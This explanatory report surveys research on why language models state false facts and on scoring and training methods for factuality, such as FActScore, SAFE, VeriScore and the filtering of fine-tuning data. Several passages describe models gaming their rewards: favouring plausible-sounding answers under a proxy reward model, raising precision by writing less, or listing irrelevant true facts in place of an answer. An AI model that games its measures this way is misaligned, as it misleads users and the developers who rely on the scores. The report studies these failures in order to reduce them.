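# Training-time methods for reducing factual errors and hallucination in language models

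## What factual errors are and why ordinary training leaves them

A language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time, and it can generate a false statement as fluently as a true one. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

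Researchers call a plausible statement by a model a *hallucination* if it is false or has no support. Some remedies give the model search results to work from without changing the model. In others, developers score the model's answers for factual accuracy, turn the scores into training data or rewards, and train the model further.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gives the usual division of hallucinations into factual errors and failures of faithfulness. A summary that moves a contract's expiry date by a year is unfaithful, and anyone with the contract can catch the mistake. A wrong birthday is a factual error, and catching it takes evidence from outside the conversation. Kalai and colleagues similarly distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the training data or reality. As an example of an intrinsic hallucination,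 they report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". This report covers factual errors, especially those in a model's *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it can recall from its weights without looking anything up.

### How developers train a model

Training begins with *pretraining*. The developer collects an enormous body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that each token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. If $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ the model's own distribution, pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss

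$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log \hat p(x)].$$

This formula does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the target is a plausible continuation, and that when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation still looks fluent and confident. This stage produces a *base model*.

The next step is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the developer trains the base model to imitate a smaller set of example answers. This turns a model that completes text into one that responds to questions.

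In *reinforcement learning* the model generates answers of its own, a scoring procedure assigns each a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model in training is the *policy*, $\pi_\theta$. A frozen copy from before this stage, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as an anchor. The usual objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big],$$

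where $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ an answer and $R$ the reward. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's own answers, and it grows as the policy drifts from the reference model. In words: earn as much reward as possible on average, but pay a charge, at a price set by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting point.

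The objective has a known optimum, $\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose a true answer gets a reward of 1, a false one gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of a true answer then rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. A model that was right 10% of the time on some question would be right about 45% of the time, but a true answer that started at one in a million would rise only to about seven in a million. Training of this kind mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives, including "I don't know", so it is a poor way to teach the model facts it lacks.

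The effect of training also depends on what $R$ measures. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, $R$ comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) warns that this network can be an imperfect proxy for truthfulness, so optimising against it may favour answers that only sound plausible. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. In mathematics and programming, developers can instead base $R$ on checking the final answer or running the code. Neither kind of reward gives a model credit for getting an obscure fact right, such as a minor figure's birthday.

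### Why pretraining leaves errors on rare facts

False training text contributes to false answers, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even when every sentence in its training data is true. The same four researchers refined the argument in a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

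Their proof ties generating text to an easier job, recognising valid text. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. Now set a yes-or-no test, "Is it valid?", in which half the items come from the true training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can sit this test: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and as an error otherwise. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of items this rule gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ for the probability that the model generates an error. Then

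$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta.$$

An error that the rule wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. The rule can also fail by rejecting valid text, which happens when the model gives that text too little probability. Pretraining leads the model to give texts below the threshold about the same total probability as they have in real text, and $\delta$ measures the difference. Valid texts below the threshold can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's probability there, so the rest must be on errors.

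A small $\delta$ is a weak form of *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if the predicted chances of rain match how often it rains. Training with cross-entropy loss tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

A base model makes errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. It rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, which birthdays lack. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, compares predicting such facts to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, which no algorithm could learn to do from the pictures.

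For facts of this sort the researchers derive a more specific bound. Call a question a *singleton* if it appears with an answer exactly once among the $N$ training examples, and let the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ be the number of singletons divided by $N$. With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\varepsilon_N,\qquad \varepsilon_N=\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N},$$

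where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has (364 if they all ask for birthdays) and $\varepsilon_N$ shrinks as the training set grows. The paper's example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is the bound with its correction terms left out, and they matter for small collections. With $\delta$ at zero, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

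The share of facts seen only once in training helps estimate errors on facts never seen, through an estimator due to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the observations in a sample occur only once, roughly a fifth of future observations will be new. When asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training text, for example, a model has no information to use, but it answers anyway because it imitates text that mostly answers such questions.

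The theorem fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear repeatedly in the training data. It fits references to books and articles less well. Publications usually turn up in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest a separate cause, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Letter-counting errors also have a different cause, which is that the model receives tokens such as "SEE" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, gets the count right.

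### Why grading by accuracy makes guessing pay

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to abstain, that is, to answer "I don't know" or decline to state a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring has limited progress on this. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however uncertain the model is. For example, a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

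The effect shows up on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the *Nature* paper's run, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but it made well over three times as many errors. Subtracting the error rate from the accuracy gives scores of −56.2 for o4-mini and −4.8 for GPT-5-mini, both lower than the zero a model would score by abstaining on every question.

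Kalai and colleagues also tested whether judging models by accuracy would discourage developers from adopting a remedy for errors. They had four frontier models of the time answer each SimpleQA question twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the remedy, even though all four models scored higher when a point was deducted for each error.

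The experiment shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination it has caused. Under the proposed explanation, the incentive acts through developers, who choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark scores. OpenAI grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly points out that Kalai's team name two causes, a missing fact and a reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them empirically.

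*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's lack of knowledge is distinct from its readiness to answer anyway. It contains more than 60,000 invented terms and entities, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions about these inventions on which a model fails to abstain, rather than the usual share of wrong answers. The rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Missing facts can hardly explain this tenfold gap, since the terms are invented, so much of it probably reflects a readiness to answer that training instilled. However, models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Wording also mattered. Across six models, the rate was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing exists and 33.4% for questions about what it means.

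### Whether a model must hallucinate

The theorem leaves room for language models that never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues make this point under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Their example is a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and returns "I don't know" to everything else. It is not calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it no longer reproduces the distribution of ordinary text, so $\delta$ is large and the bound no longer implies errors. Later training can also trade this calibration for fewer hallucinations.

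Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, do claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable for any model, and the disagreement is over whether abstaining counts as failure. One of their proofs uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running, which no algorithm can answer for every program. It shows that a model must be wrong on infinitely many programs, but it allows only the outputs 0 and 1, so the model cannot abstain. Another proof lists all possible models and constructs a "truth" that differs from each model's output on at least one question. A model that returned "I don't know" would count as hallucinating because its output didn't match that truth. These proofs establish that no model can answer every question correctly, but they leave open whether a model can avoid stating falsehoods.

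A system that rarely answers is not much use, so the practical problem is to cut errors without losing correct answers. The theorem gives little guidance on that, and its assumptions are narrow. It assumes that answers are uniformly random and independent of one another, but a person's name, for example, is some clue to their birthplace. It also counts a biography as one error whether it has one wrong date or thirty.

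### Reasoning training can make matters worse

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them to do this largely through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six benchmarks that call for long answers. An automatic procedure split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. *Factual precision* is the share of claims that the search results supported, *detail level* is the number of supported claims in an answer, and *win rate* is how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the reasoning model's answer to its counterpart's.

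| Model | Average precision | Detail level | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

For long answers the hallucination rate is one minus precision, so it rose by 13 points from Qwen 2.5 to QwQ and by 10 from V3 to R1. Precision fell on all six benchmarks. QwQ at least supplied more correct facts along with the extra false ones, while R1 supplied fewer correct ones. The win rates are more worrying, because the judge preferred the less accurate model in both pairs. A developer who trained on that judge's preferences alone would have rewarded hallucination.

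Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and code with no reward for factuality. A comparison of finished models can't confirm this, and their 2025 results cover models that are now old. Newer evidence partly conflicts with theirs. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) traces part of such gains to priming, in which generating related facts first makes the right one easier to retrieve.

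These findings are compatible, because reasoning can help a model retrieve facts stored in its weights while the training that teaches it to reason makes it more likely to answer when it lacks those facts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning systematically reduces abstention, even on unanswerable questions. It also reports that researchers disagree about whether a full pipeline of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning increases or reduces hallucination.

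If ordinary training doesn't reward accuracy about the world, the developer can add a reward that does. The developer samples answers from the model and scores each for factual support. The developer can then use the scores to choose which answers the model should imitate, to pair better answers with worse ones for direct preference optimization (DPO), or to set rewards for an online method such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), possibly with some credit for abstaining. After training, the developer has to check more than precision, because a model can raise its precision by stating less or by adding true facts that nobody asked for.

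## Scoring the factual accuracy of a long answer

A program can check the answer to a birthday question against an answer key, but a biography has no key and contains many facts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that the average ChatGPT biography contained about 35 pieces of information, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Grading the whole text as right or wrong would give a biography with one wrong date the same grade as one the model made up entirely, so they split each biography into *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checked each claim separately.

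Most later methods keep the same procedure. A language model extracts the claims, a search program retrieves evidence for each, a *verifier* decides whether the evidence supports the claim, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score.

### A worked example

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the procedure with a faulty biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. According to the biography, Ma was born in Paris in 1951, is a renowned flutist, has performed at venues like the Sydney Opera House, has made bestselling albums with the "renowned violinist, Lang Lang", and began a musical career at age ten.

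GPT-3.5 does the splitting. Its first two claims are that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951 and that Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is Paris. Both repeat the name, because a verifier that received only "He was born in 1951" would not know whom to look up. The program then finds passages about Ma in Wikipedia, and a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking compares each claim with them. Carried through to the end of the biography, the list might look like this:

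| Claim | What good evidence would show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ma was born in 1951 | 1955 | Unsupported |
| Ma's birthplace is Paris | Paris | Supported |
| Ma is a flutist | Ma is a cellist | Unsupported |
| Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House | Ma has performed there | Supported |
| Lang Lang is a violinist | Lang Lang is a pianist | Unsupported |
| Ma's career began at ten | Ma performed in public well before ten | Unsupported |

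Two of the six claims have support, so the biography's factual precision is 0.33. This score also depends on the evidence. If the retrieved passages leave out the Sydney concert, the precision of the same biography falls to 0.17. The last claim is also debatable, because people can disagree about when a career begins.

### What FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore check

FActScore is the percentage of atomic claims that a chosen knowledge source supports. For an answer $y$ with the list of claims $A_y$ and a source $C$, the score is

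$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[C\text{ supports }a],$$

and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers, leaving out those on which it abstains. Min and colleagues chose support by a named source over truth in general because sources can conflict. Their definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well. Even there, a wrong birthplace costs a model no more than a wrong middle name.

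The automated version retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia article and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. Confining the search to one article causes errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which correctly names Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's article doesn't mention the director, so FActScore counts the claim as unsupported, although the film's article confirms it.

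SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of a single article. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title, and then discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model writes search queries (five by default) and judges the claim against the results.

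SAFE took its extraction instructions from FActScore, which pull out everything in a text. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE's lists included "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". SAFE also split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, so a single fact could count several times. Its relevance check also threw out some claims worth checking.

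VeriScore, their replacement, extracts only *verifiable* claims. Each must describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. Advice, opinion and fiction yield no claims. The extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names as it extracts claims and doesn't need SAFE's rewriting step. VeriScore then uses the claim itself as the search query and gives the verifier up to ten results.

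| Method | Claims it checks | Evidence | Handling of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | All | The subject's Wikipedia article | None |
| SAFE | All that pass a relevance check | Google results, five searches per claim | Rewrites each claim after extraction |
| VeriScore | Verifiable ones only | Google results, one search per claim | Reads neighbouring sentences during extraction |

Three people compared lists of claims extracted by VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of cases. The test favoured VeriScore somewhat, since Song and colleagues asked them to choose the list with the least unverifiable content and ran SAFE without its relevance check. Still, VeriScore's extractor distinguishes between kinds of text as it should, finding about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and only 0.03 in short stories.

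VeriScore is still in use, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5 as the underlying model. VeriScore is slow because it makes many separate model calls, so Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to extract and verify all the claims in one pass, as described in *VeriFastScore*.

### How often verifiers agree with people

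Min and colleagues report an error below two percentage points for automated FActScore, but this figure compares averages over a whole set of biographies and uses the best variant for each system. On ChatGPT's biographies, a small Llama verifier combined with a word-by-word likelihood check came within 0.4 points of the human average, while ChatGPT as verifier overshot it by 6.8. ChatGPT was still better at judging single claims. It had an F1 score of 80 for spotting unsupported claims, against 71 for the Llama variant. F1 combines the share of unsupported claims that were caught with the share of flagged claims that were actually unsupported. ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, which raised its average, while the Llama variant erred in both directions and its mistakes cancelled out.

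Scoring errors that cancel out do little harm when a developer ranks models over hundreds of biographies. They matter more in training, which compares individual answers to the same prompt, each with perhaps thirty claims.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods' verdicts with human judgments on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access checked each claim, and the majority decided. FActScore's verdicts matched the majority's on 70.0% of the claims and SAFE's on 84.5%. The researchers' own method, BAFE, reached 89.3% by checking Wikipedia first and running a single Google search for each claim Wikipedia did not support. They attribute FActScore's low figure mainly to its reliance on one article. They suggest that BAFE beat SAFE with fewer searches because the extra searches mostly returned duplicates and search snippets often lack the context that an article provides.

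Biographies are an easy case, and scoring accuracy on them does not fully carry over to other subjects. Tian and colleagues had people check answers from a Llama model before and after factuality training. On biographies, FActScore put accuracy at 67% before training and 92% after, while the human checks put it at 58% and 85%. On medical questions, the FActScore figures were 53% and 81%, and the human figures were 66% and 84%. FActScore was too high on biographies and too low on medical questions, but it correctly ranked the trained model higher on both.

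The most informative test of VeriScore is in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), for which two of the team labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore matched them on 84% of claims. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. At these rates, a measured precision of 35%, about what an untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored on biographies, would correspond to a real share of supported claims near 57%. This estimate is rough because it rests on about 200 claims that were clear enough for both annotators to agree on. Across all the claims that both labelled, they agreed only 78% of the time, which limits how well any verifier could do.

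### Where the errors come from

The most common problem is missing evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by their ChatGPT verifier and found that in 70% of them the retrieved passages neither supported nor contradicted the claim. Some facts are hard to check from a passage alone. For instance, a verifier may need to read the whole article to establish that an actor did not appear in a film. In another 17% of the wrong verdicts, the right passage was retrieved, but other passages led the model to the wrong answer.

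Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against web search results. The annotators found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive, nearly all of the last group because the results did not cover some part of the claim. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so by this count only about 6% of unsupported claims had evidence against them. The hallucination rate therefore includes true statements that the search did not confirm.

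The choice of source matters more when the source is narrow. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote at length. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. *FactAlign* (2024) reports little effect from replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE. The Wikipedia version's counts correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But its retriever wasn't limited to one article, and a high correlation doesn't rule out a large, consistent drop in the counts.

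Vague or badly formed claims cause errors that better evidence can't fix. One claim in Song and colleagues' sample mentioned "a systematic review" in a journal without identifying the review. Amatya and colleagues' annotators agreed that 24 of their 300 items were not claims. VeriScore had also counted bare song titles as supported claims, and had given separate credit for describing the same woman as "a community leader" and "an community leader". Extraction is also unstable. When the team scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers produced identical lists of claims.

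Verifiers also score some kinds of writing higher than others. Song and colleagues examined 80 claims and found that the supported ones resembled encyclopedia entries, which a search snippet can confirm almost word for word. Explanations score lower. Claims from answers to "explain like I'm five" questions averaged 12 words, against 7 for FActScore's biography claims, and they often assert a connection between facts. For example, snippets may confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that he has a reputation as a martial artist, but they are less likely to confirm that the victory "solidified" the reputation. A model can therefore score better by listing facts than by explaining how they are connected.

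### Using the model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues also devised a score that needs no reference texts, which would help in specialised fields where good documents are hard to find. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims as before and turns each into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A language model, usually the one the developer is about to train, then answers the question 20 times. The program groups equivalent answers, and the share of answers in the largest group is the claim's score. If 14 of 20 answers give the same birth year, that claim scores 0.70. The text's score is the average of its claims' scores.

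The method relies on the model being calibrated, so that agreement among its answers indicates accuracy. Preference data built by grouping answers with simple word matching gave better results than data built by using GPT-3.5 to judge equivalence. Tian and colleagues suspect that this is because word matching errs consistently in one direction, which distorts a ranking less than errors in both directions.

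As defined, the score doesn't depend on whether the most common answer matches the claim in the text. If the model answers "the cello" 20 times out of 20, the claim that Ma is a flutist still scores 1.0. The score measures how consistently the model answers a question about the subject of the claim, and it works as a score for the claim itself only because what a model writes usually matches the answer it gives consistently.

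A worse failure occurs when the model repeats a common misconception in all 20 answers, because the false claim then gets a perfect score and training on that score would reinforce the mistake. Min and colleagues found an error like this with the architect Samuel Oboh. A verifier without evidence accepted the claim that Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. A method that compared the claim with other biographies sampled from the same model also accepted it, as did a verifier that read retrieved passages, so evidence does not always overcome a strong prior.

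On the full set of ChatGPT biographies, checking claims against other samples from the model gave an F1 score of 48 for finding unsupported claims, compared with 62 when the same verifier used Wikipedia passages. Labelling every claim unsupported would have scored 58. Tian and colleagues' method differs in detail, but it also relies on consistency among the model's own samples.

Loosely worded questions cause the opposite error, low scores for true claims. Tian and colleagues warn that "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might draw "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would make it look as if the model didn't know his instrument. When Min and colleagues tested a similar question-based check, the expected answer to a question about Oboh's job was "architect", but the answer returned was "vice president". Both are correct, but the program marked the claim unsupported.

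### Looking for contradictions in the whole answer

A verifier can also check the whole answer at once instead of splitting it. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, retrieve the eight most relevant chunks of text from a set of web pages and give them to a verifier together with the question and the full answer. The verifier checks only for contradictions, and the answer scores 1 if the verifier finds none and 0 if it finds any. The birth year alone would give the Ma biography a score of 0.

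They argue that stylistic bias and noise in retrieval and verification can affect graded scores. A model can raise a graded score slightly by rephrasing a claim until it passes, whereas an all-or-nothing score gives no partial credit for such changes. Checking the answer in one pass also takes much less computation.

The contradiction check differs from VeriScore mainly in how it treats claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. If no document mentions a prize that the model invented, VeriScore counts the claim as unsupported, while the contradiction check does not count it as an error. The contradiction check gives the better result when the unmentioned claim is true but obscure. Inconclusive evidence seems to be common, since Song and colleagues' evidence contradicted 9 claims and left 135 open. Chen, Asai and colleagues use passages from full web pages, which should expose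 more contradictions than search snippets do. However, they collect the pages in advance by searching with a reference answer to each question, so the pages are less likely to cover other facts that a model brings up.

All-or-nothing scoring also gives an answer with one wrong date the same score as an answer with thirty errors, and a single false alarm from the verifier fails a perfect answer. If a verifier had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct statement, it would reject about a quarter of flawless answers with 30 statements.

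### Why precision alone misleads

Even with a perfect verifier, precision would be a poor target, because a model can raise it by writing less. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision was 94.5% at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. To test whether early mistakes lead to later ones, the researchers inserted a false fact into the first sentence and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography hardly changed. They conclude that precision falls with length because the model uses up the facts it recalls reliably and moves on to details it recalls less reliably.

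The usual correction is to require a certain number of supported claims. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in an answer, $T$ the number of all claims, and $K$ the number of supported claims that earns full marks for completeness. Then

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K},$$

where $P$ is precision, $R_K$ is recall at $K$, and $F_1@K$ is their harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are reasonably high. An answer with no supported claims scores zero. With $K=20$, a detailed answer and a very cautious one compare as follows:

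| Answer | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 supported claims of 16 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 supported claims of 3 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The cautious answer ranks first on precision but behind the detailed one on F1@20. Rankings of real models also change with the metric. *HalluLens* (2025) cites results on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, at 95.0.

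The formula does not determine the right $K$. LongFact's evaluation bases it on the lengths people prefer. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models produce in each domain, which gave 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. A model's score then depends on which other models are tested. Amatya and colleagues scored the same set of biographies with the values of $K$ that different groups of models produced, and F1@K ranged from 0.44 at $K=5$ to 0.33 at $K=29$. A high $K$ also penalises answers that are short because the question needs no more.

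Recall at $K$ is recall only in a limited sense, because it counts supported claims regardless of which facts the answer should contain. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Any other true claims would count equally toward $K$, even if they were about a different subject. Chen and colleagues, whose comparison of reasoning models appears in the previous section, encountered this problem early in their training experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their model said that he is an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law instead, and listed many correct facts about it. Such an answer scores well on both precision and recall at $K$.

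SAFE's relevance check would address this, but Song and colleagues left it out of VeriScore because it removed good claims. Zhao and colleagues also dropped it because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied. Amatya and colleagues restored a relevance filter in 2026, and it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied questions. Part of that drop comes from the filter's own errors, since their annotators confirmed 99% of the claims it kept as relevant but only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant.

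## Choosing training text that does not teach the model to guess

Checking claims one by one is also useful before fine-tuning, because the example answers contain many claims that the model may not have learned. One answer in LIMA, a small set of high-quality examples, cites "Klämbt, 2009" for a statement about how glial cells migrate in the brain. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, suspect that this reference is too obscure for a model to have absorbed in pretraining. If so, the model cannot work it out from the question, but it can still learn to answer questions of this kind with precise citations. It may then supply citations for other questions whether or not it has learned any.

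To avoid this, a developer can find out what the base model knows and keep the example answers within those limits.

### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

Several researchers had already suspected that new facts in fine-tuning data encourage hallucination when Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, set up a controlled test. They used the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions built from the database Wikidata. To see what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

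| Category | Most probable answer | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right, but some random samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right, and neither is any sample | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

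Next they built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share of Unknown questions from 0% to 100%. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on a separate development set peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it could reproduce most of the known training answers but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and its test accuracy was lower. The drops reached 14 points, or 6 points on types of question that were absent from training. A simple regression fitted the results well:

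$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the training set and the two $N$s count the known and unknown training facts that the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact thus did about as much harm as learning a known one did good.

Much of the loss was in facts the model had known well. A model trained only on Unknown questions answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its best point, but 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained on HighlyKnown questions instead answered 98.4% correctly after 50 passes.

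Either stopping training early or removing the Unknown questions avoided most of the damage. But filtering can be too strict. Training only on HighlyKnown questions gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training only on MaybeKnown ones. The MaybeKnown questions seem to give the model practice at retrieving facts it recalls unreliably.

### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

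Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what a model learns from examples it cannot answer. Their hypothesis is that it lowers its training loss by settling on a single "blind guess" for all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer to question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The guess $P$ is a distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. Under the hypothesis, the model will fall back on this distribution whenever it is later asked an unfamiliar question.

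They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

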